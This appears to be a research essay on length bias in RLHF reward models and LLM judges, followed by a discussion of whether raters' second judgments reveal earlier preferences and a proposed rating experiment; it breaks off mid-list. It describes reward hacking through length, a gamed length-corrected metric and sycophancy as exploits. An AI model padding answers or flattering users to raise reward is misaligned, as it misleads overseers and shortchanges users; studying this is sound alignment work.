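Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, looked at what longer answers offer that shorter ones lack. They had GPT-4 answer the same requests with and without various instructions on how to answer. People preferred its answer to the ordinary one 61.6% of the time when it was told to be detailed, and 10.8% of the time when it was told to be concise.

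Hu and colleagues tested whether length helps when it adds no information, using GPT-4 as the judge. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated detail also did badly. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects verdicts mainly because longer answers contain more information.

This fits the idea that people want detail, but an answer pasted three times is easier to spot than padding that resembles information. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 as judge chose a very long discussion of context and nuance, while people chose a much shorter answer. A hurried rater could make the same mistake as GPT-4, especially on a subject less familiar than tweets.

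A wish for detail is hard to separate from the use of length as a sign of quality, because a rater who wants detail but can't tell it from padding will approve of both. One could mark the sentences that add nothing and ask the rater to choose again. If the rater then chose the shorter answer, that would suggest they had overestimated how much information the longer one contained.

### Reward gains from length

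Researchers noticed early on that RLHF made answers longer, but largely dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this lengthening mattered. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, small by current standards, in three settings. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote one reply under a helpful prompt and another under an unhelpful one, and the first counted as preferred without any human judgment.

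Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. If training only replaced typical 100-token answers with typical 200-token ones, overall reward would rise, because the reward model scores longer answers higher, but the average within each band would stay the same. The gain within bands therefore estimates how much of the increase in reward came from something other than length.

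They also replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly that length gets a reward of 1, and the reward falls steadily as the answer gets longer or shorter. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning, using language models instead of human judges.

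| Setting | Average tokens before and after ordinary training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because answers before and after training differed so much in length that few bands contained both. When a heavier penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, the share rose to 15%. Stack may look better partly because its answers were already near the maximum length, which left little room to gain reward by adding words.

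The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated judges may favor long answers, but a further comparison suggests that this bias doesn't fully explain the improvement. They sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from length-only training, yet they won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model stopped the trained model from reaching its target length by repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive. If so, a reward for length alone can produce some of the detail that people want.

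On WebGPT, the learned reward model still had little advantage over the length formula. Training against the reward model gave a win rate only 2 points higher, with answers averaging 230 tokens, compared with 118 for the length formula.

In the more recent *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues still call length bias a particularly significant concern among the superficial features that models exploit.

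### When the reward model overshoots the raters

The preferences in these datasets only mildly favoured longer answers. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But when Singhal and colleagues' reward models scored eight answers to the same question, the scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

A high correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that the reward model exaggerated raters' tendency to choose longer answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.23. If the model has learned little else that predicts people's choices, small gaps like this make up most of the variation in its scores. That is plausible for WebGPT, where the reward model predicted only 61.5% of choices correctly. Length could then dominate the ranking even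 if the model had estimated its effect correctly, and optimization would push the language model towards longer answers.

Retraining provides better evidence that reward models exaggerate raters' preference for length. Singhal and colleagues added artificial pairs to the training data in which an answer to the right question was preferred to an answer to a different one. The correlations between reward and length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, but the reward models predicted the recorded preferences as well as before on RLCD and slightly better on WebGPT and Stack. Much of their original dependence on length had therefore not helped them predict those preferences.

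*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's human comparisons. The researchers trained two ordinary reward models, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Gemma2-9B. Both models agreed with people about 81% of the time on test pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. When people had chosen the shorter one, the Qwen model agreed 57% of the time and the Gemma model 48%, slightly below chance.

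Some imbalance is expected, because people chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs and a model with no other clue does best by guessing the longer one. But after Zhao and colleagues corrected the Gemma model for length, its agreement with raters rose to 66% on pairs where the shorter answer had won, and from 66.4% to 67.3% over all pairs. Two older corrections also improved its overall agreement. The Qwen model's overall agreement fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. These overall changes are small, but a correction that discards information about length ought to make a model worse at predicting raters, unless the model had been relying on length too heavily.

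Favoring the longer answer in these cases misses what people preferred at the time, because they saw both answers and picked the shorter one.

Wu concludes that a reward model still ranks answers by length when its training labels carry no information about what raters chose. Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the pairs. Swapping half the labels makes them random, and Wu reports that this raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39.

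The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, then fell to 0.15 with half swapped, as the scores bunched together near zero. The size of the rise is therefore uncertain. But the Spearman figure alone supports the narrower conclusion, since a model that had learned nothing would not consistently rank longer answers higher.

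Even raters who have no view and guess at random may leave the reward model with a bias towards longer answers, through some property of the model or its training. When the reward model trained on noise was used to choose the best of up to 64 answers, the chosen answers scored no better under the model trained on clean labels. Their scores under the noise-trained model kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

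### How length correction works

The best-known correction for length bias applies to evaluation, not training. In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 prefers the evaluated model's answer. The baseline model scored 50% against itself, but 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

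Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They began by splitting the judge's preference into three parts:

P(model m preferred) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

model = θₘ − θ_b

length = φ × tanh(difference in length / s)

instruction = (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The logistic function is the same as the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry formula. The θ terms are the general strengths of the evaluated model m and the baseline b. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and φ is how strongly the judge leans toward longer answers. Because tanh levels off at 1, each additional stretch of text adds less than the one before. In the instruction term, γₓ is how difficult request x is for the baseline, and the ψ terms let the two models differ in how they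 handle difficult requests.

Dubois and colleagues fitted these values to the judge's recorded verdicts, then set the length term to zero and recalculated the probability for each request. The average of those probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose two models are equally strong, the instruction term is zero and φ is 0.8. If the evaluated model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61, and the formula predicts that the judge will prefer that answer 65% of the time. At three standard deviations, the prediction rises only to 69%. Setting the length term to zero makes the prediction 50% in both cases.

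The correction greatly reduced the effect of asking for detail. The baseline model scored 41.9% when asked to be concise and 51.6% when asked to be verbose. The ranking of models also moved closer to the ranking from human votes in Chatbot Arena, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. Nobody had corrected those votes for length, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 as a judge had favoured length more than people did, or that some developers had lengthened their models' answers to suit GPT-4.

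The same method works on human votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression that ranks the models. It divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

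Correcting a leaderboard comes too late to change what a model learned, so Zhao and colleagues corrected the reward model instead. They first trained it in the ordinary way, which left in its bias toward longer answers. Then they trained a much smaller model to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and dipped slightly for some long answers. A fixed penalty per word would not have matched this curve.

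In the last stage, the reward model was still trained to predict which answer people had chosen, but with a penalty equal to the absolute correlation between its scores and the small model's predictions from length. Training alternated between the two models every eight steps so that the small model could keep detecting any remaining dependence on length.

When Zhao and colleagues used the corrected reward models to choose the best of eight answers, the average chosen answer fell from 148 to 125 tokens with Qwen and from 179 to 123 with Gemma. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the chosen answers more often than before, even without any correction to its verdicts. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, at least some of the words that the old reward models had favoured apparently did not improve its verdicts.

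### What a preference without length leaves out

Dubois and colleagues state that their method makes a simplifying assumption, that one wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. This is harmless if length affects only presentation, but if extra length carries content that people want, setting the length difference to zero also removes part of what they were judging.

Correcting a win rate for length can give incomplete answers too much credit. Dubois and colleagues found this when they tried to game their own length-corrected measure. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the simplest version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness. Restraining the length term lowered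 the figure to 12.2%. The truncated answers had lost because almost everything in them was missing, and a regression on length can't directly distinguish a short answer from an incomplete one.

Hu and colleagues' human votes allow a rough check on the corrected figures. People compared GPT-4's answers with the usual baseline, and also with new reference answers written to fall in the same 200-word band as GPT-4's. The second comparison comes close to observing what the regression estimates.

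| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human votes, usual baseline | Length-corrected estimate | Human votes, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

For the first two instructions, the estimate is much closer to the votes at similar length than to the votes against the usual baseline. It fails for the third, where people still preferred the answers when length was similar, but the corrected figure puts them slightly behind the baseline. That instruction had made the answers both longer and better, and the regression appears to have attributed some of the improvement to length. The check is imperfect because answers of 60 and 190 words fall in the same length band, and the regression used GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

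The correction isn't meant to predict how people vote on the answers as written, so a gap between the corrected figures and ordinary human votes is a fault only if somebody presents the corrected figures as what people really prefer. Hu and colleagues take the gap as proof that the correction is unreliable, because length affects human preference, but the gap alone doesn't show this.

Work on reward models often takes that further step. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model alongside a larger one to absorb the effect of length, then discarded the small one. They argued that a strong correlation between reward and length contradicts human intent, because helpfulness "should not be solely determined by its length". Few would disagree, but it doesn't follow that length should count for nothing.

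Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, explicitly make the stronger claim that an ideal reward model would give an answer the same score whatever its length, and that any direct influence of length on raters' choices is bias. They acknowledge that it is hard to produce the comparison this requires, such as a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that differs only in length. A shorter version that omits only repetition should keep its score. But if the answer explains how to prepare an appeal and the shorter version omits the list of documents to enclose, the person appealing has good reason to mark it down.

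Wang and colleagues lack such pairs, so they sort answers into bands by length and penalize the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between bands. But if the longer answers in the data are better on average because they include steps that the shorter ones skip, a model that avoids the penalty entirely has to underrate them.

Zhao and colleagues are more cautious about their own correction. They write that whether human preferences are entirely independent of length "remains a question worthy of further investigation", and note that people often rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones. Li and colleagues also warn that longer answers may have more substance, as when an answer to a reasoning question sets out its steps. They call their analysis observational and would like to run randomized trials.

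Length correction can therefore show that a reward model or judge depends on length more than its raters do. But it starts from the assumption that length should count for nothing, so it can't show how much a person would want length to count.

### Requests that state a length

Another approach is to ask the user how long the answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests leave the desired length undefined. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences, a few paragraphs or several pages, depending on circumstances such as whether the person is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. Most corrections assume that each request has one best length, which the data have obscured. On this view, a request may have no best length until someone supplies more context.

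The remedy is to add a length limit, such as "300 words or less", to the request and train on pairs ranked according to that limit. Suppose raters preferred a 250-word answer to a 100-word one. The method makes two training examples from that pair without changing either answer. In one, the limit is just above 250 words, so both answers comply and the longer one still ranks higher. In the other, the limit is between 100 and 250 words, and the shorter answer ranks higher because the longer one exceeds the limit.

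A reward model that ignored length could not learn that an answer should stay within a user's length limit, and neither could one that always favoured longer answers. Models of the time did often exceed such limits. In tests with limits short enough to be demanding, a GPT-4 Turbo release from April 2024 exceeded them 49% of the time, though newer models may do better. An answer that exceeds a stated limit fails a standard that the user set before seeing any answer.

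However, the experiment doesn't show what lengths people want, because the researchers based each limit on the shortest of three leading models' answers to the request. Someone asked to name a limit for the Coco Gauff request might pick 300 because it is a round number, then change it after seeing what fits. A stated limit gives the model a definite target, but the number may be no more settled than a choice between two answers.

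### Seeing two answers or one

RLHF raters usually see two answers side by side, while most users see one. An experiment published in 1996 by the psychologist Christopher Hsee suggests why this could change how much weight people give to length. He asked people to imagine they were music students looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

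| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Average price offered by people who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Average price offered by people who saw only one | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number had little influence until they saw a dictionary with twice as many. A torn cover, however, looks bad even without a comparison.

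The same could happen with chatbot answers. A rater who sees one answer listing six documents to enclose with a tax appeal and another listing three will notice that the second is less complete. A user who receives only the second has no reason to think three is too few, but can tell without a comparison that an answer takes too long to get to the date. Comparing answers side by side may therefore lead raters to give completeness more weight, and tedious reading less, than they would in ordinary use. If so, reward models learn a stronger preference for length than users would show.

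This extrapolates from dictionaries to chatbots. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators sometimes reversed a verdict when the format changed, but the study doesn't show whether length contributed to the reversals. A direct test would show the same answers alone to some people and in pairs to others, and vary their length while keeping accuracy fixed.

Even if the effect exists, the side-by-side view isn't necessarily the distorted one. A music student has good reason to care about the number of entries, and seeing both dictionaries helped people take it into account. Someone who never learns that an answer left out three documents may be satisfied with it and still have the appeal rejected. But a rater who isn't appealing anything doesn't need to search six paragraphs for a date, so they may undervalue brevity.

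People might judge length differently after using an answer. For example, a paragraph on late appeals is clutter to someone who files on time but the most useful part of the answer to someone who misses the deadline. The Stack preferences come closer to this kind of judgment than most preference data, because programmers can try a solution before voting for it. In that data, the longer answer won in 59.6% of pairs. But upvotes don't show how many voters had tried the code, or whether they valued the extra explanation or only that the code worked.

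## What a rater's considered judgment can show

A programmer who runs a piece of code before voting on it knows something that a rater who only reads the code doesn't. If the programmer then votes against the answer that looked better, the vote alone doesn't show whether they wanted working code all along or have started to care about something else.

The rater choosing between a brisk reply and a warm one to somebody anxious about giving a talk gives usefulness a weight of 0.7 and comfort a weight of 0.3. The rater picks the brisk reply, which totals 6.8 against 6.2 for the warm one. Suppose the rater then learns that several of the brisk reply's tips are wrong and cuts its usefulness score from 8 to 5. Its total falls to 4.7, and the rater switches to the warm reply without changing the weights. Now suppose instead that the tips are fine, but a colleague remarks that someone in a panic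 can't take in advice. If the remark leads the rater to weight usefulness and comfort equally, the brisk reply totals 6 and the warm one 7, so the rater again switches to the warm reply, but without changing any scores.

The rater who learned about the bad tips applied the same standard to better information, which supports the claim that their first choice missed something they already wanted. The colleague's remark doesn't support that claim, because the rater used a weight of 0.7 when they first chose, even if 0.5 may be wiser.

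Even if a rater switches their choice while their weights stay fixed, this shows only that they held the preference when they first chose. They may have settled on the weight of 0.7 while reading the two replies. To show that they held the preference earlier, researchers need something the rater said or did before seeing the replies.

### What changes on a second look

"On reflection" can refer to at least six different things, which affect beliefs and weights differently.

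| What the rater gets | Effect on beliefs | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Often changes them, because the rater can check more | May change them, because more considerations come to mind |
| Corrected facts | Changes them | Usually leaves them alone, but may draw attention to accuracy |
| Knowledge of the outcome | Changes them | May change them, if the rater lived through the outcome |
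| An argument | May change them | Often changes them |
| News that something influenced the choice | Changes what the rater believes about the choice | May change them, if the rater starts to distrust that feature |
| A request to state a general rule beforehand | Mostly leaves them alone | Makes them explicit, and may create them |

Giving raters more time is the hardest change to interpret, because it could change what they believe about an answer or what they prefer. A rater on a reading task with an hour instead of three minutes could search the passage for a suspicious quotation and find that the model had invented it. The same rater could also spend the hour thinking about whether clarity matters more than completeness. Researchers can separate the two effects only by asking what the rater believes about each answer before and after the extra time.

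Correcting a fact comes closest to changing only a rater's beliefs. But telling a rater that answer A gives the wrong date also implies that somebody thinks the date matters. If the mistake is trivial, the rater may then reject an answer they would still have chosen had they found the mistake themselves. Researchers can reduce this risk by listing the faults of both answers, including omissions and repetition.

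Judgments made after an outcome reflect luck as well as new information. Someone who followed sound advice to file early may regret it because the tax office lost the form. Living through an outcome can also change what a person cares about, and the shoppers' hindsight ratings don't rule this out. When a user tells Claude that they regret sending a message it wrote, the regret could come from a value they already held or from one they formed because of the consequences.

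Raters who learn what influenced their first choice have reason to doubt it, but they won't necessarily make a better one. A rater who hears that people tend to pick longer answers may realize that length swayed them. But they don't yet know whether the longer answer was worse, and they may overcorrect by rejecting detail they needed.

The advantage of stating a rule beforehand is that no particular answer can influence it. Someone who says "tell me when I'm wrong" before describing a quarrel has asked for candour before seeing a flattering reply. But they may have made the rule up when asked, without imagining how it would feel to be told they're wrong.

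### Arguments for and against a rule

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put hypothetical gambles to Leonard Savage, a statistician who was developing a theory of rational choice. As Savage later presented the problem, the first choice was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage chose the certain $500,000 in the first and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the second.

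These choices broke one of his own axioms, the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances where both give the same result. Savage restated the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and saw that, within each pair, 89 tickets paid the same whichever option he took. With the other 11 tickets, he faced the same choice in both pairs. He reversed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

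It is unclear whether this was a change in belief. Savage knew all the odds from the start, though he had not noticed that the two pairs of gambles shared a structure. Redrawing them also removed the appeal of certainty, which Allais considered a good reason for taking the $500,000. Someone who values certainty can agree with every figure in Savage's table and still keep both original choices.

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people problems of this kind, then showed those who had broken the rule an argument for it and those who had followed it an argument for breaking it. Few changed their choices, and breaking the rule remained the most common pattern.

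The sample was small and no money was at stake. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) point out in *Reconsidering mistakes* that violations also persisted in a larger repetition with real payoffs. There, about as many people dropped the rule after reading the case against it as adopted it after reading the case for it.

If opposing arguments each change some people's minds, what people say after hearing an argument depends partly on which one they hear. A developer could show the case for candour to raters who had picked a flattering reply, see some of them switch, and conclude that they had wanted candour all along. But showing the case for kindness to raters who had picked the candid reply might make just as many switch. Without that comparison, the developer could mistake a preference the argument created for one the raters already held.

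### Breaking a rule one has endorsed

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used people's own rules instead of an expert's argument. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, six rules for choosing between lotteries. One was transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also choose A over C. Another, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that anyone who picks A from A, B and C also pick A when only A and B are on offer.

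Participants could let a rule make a choice for them or make the choice themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. They then chose among lotteries in 33 problems. Earlier researchers had used many of these problems to get people to violate such rules. Finally, whenever someone had broken a rule they had endorsed, they saw the rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

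Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to check whether people would endorse any rule they were shown. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. About 85% of people endorsed the ordinary rules, and about 10% endorsed the opposites.

Endorsing a rule did not make people follow it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. When they saw the conflict, they responded as follows:

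| Rule broken | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six ordinary rules | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Stochastic dominance | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six opposite rules | 33% | 35% | 20% |

Independence is closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Stochastic dominance requires people to choose one lottery over another if, for every amount, it gives a better chance of winning more than that amount.

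When someone revises a choice to fit their own rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choice as a mistake, because the person now has strictly more information about what the rule implies. Of these experiments, theirs gives the best evidence that reflection can recover an earlier commitment. Participants had stated the rule before they saw the lotteries, nobody told them whether to give up the rule or the choice, and they gave up the choice more than three times as often.

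However, a consistency rule doesn't determine which choice was wrong. Someone who picks A from three lotteries and B from two can comply by changing either choice. Similarly, a rater who prefers a long answer in one comparison and a short one in a similar comparison may agree that the verdicts conflict without knowing which to change. Both the original choices and the revision could have been constructed. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants reported switching to follow the rule on the choices that "troubled me most", which sounds more like using the rule to settle an open question than recalling a preference they already held.

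People also change their choices to fit rules that make no sense. They did so in 20% of conflicts with the opposite rules. In an online version with 500 people, which tested only independence, participants changed their lottery choices in 31% of conflicts with the rule and the same share of conflicts with its opposite. More reflective participants were no more willing to conform. Those with above-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection dropped the independence rule about as often as they changed their choices, while those with lower scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule.

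Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. When people revised their choices, they favoured the ordinary rule over its opposite for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects. For the other four rules, the reanalysis found no solid evidence that people regarded violations as mistakes. The data could hardly have provided such evidence for some of these rules, since people broke the opposites of two of them only seven and eight times. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the more complex rules may be hard to apply even after an explanation, in which case people could fail to resolve a conflict because they don't see it.

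People may also sometimes have good reasons to break a rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, designed their problems around such reasons. In one, each of two lotteries has a 20% chance of paying €30. The better lottery has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, the other a 58% chance. But the €30 prizes fall on different numbers, so anyone who takes the better lottery has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that the other would have paid €30. Someone who dreads that regret may knowingly choose the worse lottery.

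Herweg and colleagues also left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the ordinary ones look good by comparison. They let people reconsider every relevant choice, whether or not it conflicted with anything. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. Of the violations they could classify this way, roughly 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

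The reversal from Nielsen and Rehbeck's result is partly due to the choice of problems. Both teams picked lotteries that were likely to produce violations, and Herweg and colleagues looked for ones that gave people a reason to violate, so neither percentage estimates how often people err in general. The comparison suggests that raters who take a second look will correct more of the choices that had little to support them than of those that served something they can defend. For example, few raters will defend choosing a wrong date once they know it is wrong, but many could defend choosing the kinder reply.

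### Reflection that distorts or replaces a judgment

The second judgments discussed so far were made with more information or more thought, but more thought can take people further from a good answer. In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked for a consumer magazine. The students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings when they simply tasted the jams, and 0.11 when they first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons while choosing courses were less inclined to pick those that previous students had rated highly.

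Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people give more weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. A taster may find it easier to write about lumps than about flavour, and then rate the jam on its lumps. This is a change in weights, since no fact about the jam has changed. The experiment shows that the students' ratings departed from expert opinion, which isn't the same as their own preferences, since someone may reasonably like a jam that experts don't. A 1993 follow-up used a more personal standard, students' satisfaction with a poster they chose to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied some weeks later.

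Asking raters to justify each choice may have the same effect, because it is easier to write that an answer "covers more points" than to say why a shorter one was more pleasant to read. Requiring a justification could then strengthen length bias in the data while appearing to make raters more careful.

A second judgment can also replace a good first one. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) extended their earlier experiments on swapped photographs to see what happened to later choices. Forty people chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and the participant explained why they had chosen it. Participants then rated the faces and chose again from all the pairs, this time without any tricks.

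People made the same choice again 93% of the time when the experimenter had handed them the photograph they had chosen, but only 57% of the time when the experimenter had swapped it. At the end, they also rated each face separately on a 10-point scale. The face they had originally chosen averaged 1.2 points more than the other face without a swap, but only 0.2 points more after a swap.

When people didn't notice a swap, they repeated their original choice 44% of the time, but that figure may exaggerate the effect. People with weaker preferences were probably less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway. The comparison between 93% and 57% avoids this problem because it includes both noticed and unnoticed swaps.

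Seeing the rejected face for longer doesn't seem to explain the change. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues openly handed some people the face they had turned down and had them look at it for ten seconds. These people repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had been tricked into believing they had chosen the other face. The researchers conclude that people infer what they like partly from what they think they chose.

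The 93% suggests that most participants had a fairly stable preference between the faces, at least during the session, and would have passed the usual test of asking twice. Yet holding a false belief about which face they had chosen, and defending that choice for a few seconds, was enough to change many participants' preferences. The first judgment was more plausibly the person's own. The experiment produced the later one, although it was more elaborately reasoned, and researchers who had seen only the second round could not have known that.

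### The dispute over purified preferences

Economists who study irrational behaviour often try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control, and use that as the standard of what is good for them. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification" and argued that it rests on a dubious picture of the mind, in which a rational chooser with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. On this picture, correcting for the errors reveals the person's true preferences.

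Infante and colleagues imagined someone with an ordinary person's tastes and feelings who could reason perfectly. In a cafeteria where people tend to take whichever dessert is at the front, this person might still want cake more when the cake is in front and fruit more when the fruit is. The person knows where the cake is and has made no mistake in reasoning, because logic doesn't require that wanting cake be unaffected by its position. Removing every error may therefore leave preferences that still vary with the setting.

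A rater might prefer a warm reply when the instructions mention feelings and a brisk one when they mention practical use. Rest, accurate information and unlimited time might not remove this difference, because the rater may understand both replies perfectly and still change their preference with the instructions.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that preferences can be purified without assuming an inner rational chooser. He treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, and this evidence is better when people are well informed and judge with their own interests in mind. On this view, an adviser who discounts a choice that someone made because of a false belief is improving the evidence, without claiming to have found a hidden set of consistent preferences.

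Hausman's reply gives a developer good reason to prefer a rater's informed verdict on the tax deadline to their uninformed one, which is more than a critic of purification might want to allow. It doesn't establish that the rater already held the informed verdict in some form, as the prior-preference reading needs, because the reply's standard is what is good for the person. If a developer trains a model to be candid because candour serves users better, the justification is users' welfare, and it would be misleading to say that users had preferred candour all along.

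The dispute matters more for warmth, length and tone than for plain factual errors. A rater can know everything relevant about two answers and still have to decide how much each of these qualities counts.

### Signs of an earlier preference

No single second judgment can show that a rater already had a preference, but four observations would make it more likely.

The rater may call their first choice a mistake, which distinguishes "I didn't notice the date was wrong" from "I feel differently today". This is more convincing if they say so without prompting and name a fact they didn't know. But people are bad at reporting their own reasons, as when they explained choosing photographs that had been swapped for the ones they chose, and some revise sensible choices to fit a nonsensical rule. The share of raters who call a choice a mistake should therefore be compared with a baseline, for example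 the share who do so when they have learned nothing new.

If different kinds of reflection, such as extra time, a list of errors and a warning about flattery, all move raters towards the candid reply, any one of them is less likely to have created the preference. This agreement is weaker evidence if every method draws attention to accuracy, because the methods will then tend to produce the same result even when raters had no settled view of how to weigh accuracy against warmth.

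If the new judgment lasts, that can rule out a passing mood, but it doesn't tell us much about where the preference came from. A verdict that disappears within a week probably depended on whatever was on the person's mind, but some constructed preferences last too. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but the screen had shown only nonsense symbols. People gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, and part of the effect remained up to three years later.

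Finally, earlier statements may predict the second judgment. This is the only one of the four that uses evidence from before the first choice, so it bears most directly on whether the preference is older than the rating task. It is also a hard test to pass, since people who endorsed rules for choosing lotteries broke them as often as people who didn't, and people who said comfort from an AI mattered little to them may enjoy it once they get it. The statements have to be specific enough to predict particular choices, including how much of one quality the person would give up for another. "I value honesty" predicts almost nothing, because nearly everyone will agree with it.

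These signs can mislead in different ways. A rater eager to please might readily admit a mistake, but would be less likely to keep the new view a month later unprompted. The experiment might also create a preference that lasts a month, but there would be no reason to expect the rater's earlier statements to predict it.

### An experiment with pairs of answers

An experiment on chatbot answers could look for all four signs in the same people. Researchers could recruit 1,000 regular chatbot users and have each compare 12 pairs of answers, four for each exploit. In the accuracy pairs, the more confident answer contains a planted error. In the sycophancy pairs, participants describe disagreements of their own. One reply takes their side, and the other, equally polite, raises a fair objection. In the length pairs, both answers are correct, and the longer one adds some useful detail and some repetition.

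A week before rating, half the participants answer questions about trade-offs, such as how much extra reading they would accept for one more useful point, or whether they would want to hear an objection if it spoiled their evening. The researchers use the answers to estimate how much weight each person gives each consideration, and record a prediction for every pair of responses before the person sees it. The other half answer unrelated questions. If stating a preference creates one, the two groups should choose differently.

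In the first session, participants have three minutes to choose between the two answers. They then score each answer for accuracy, completeness and kindness, which records their beliefs separately from their choice. For the second look, the researchers randomly assign them to five groups of 200:

- One group sees the pairs again with nothing new.
- One has 15 minutes for each pair and can search the web.
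- One sees notes on the errors, omissions and repetition in both answers.
- One reads an argument for one of the two answers, picked at random.
- One learns which features tend to win raters' approval, but not which answer is better.

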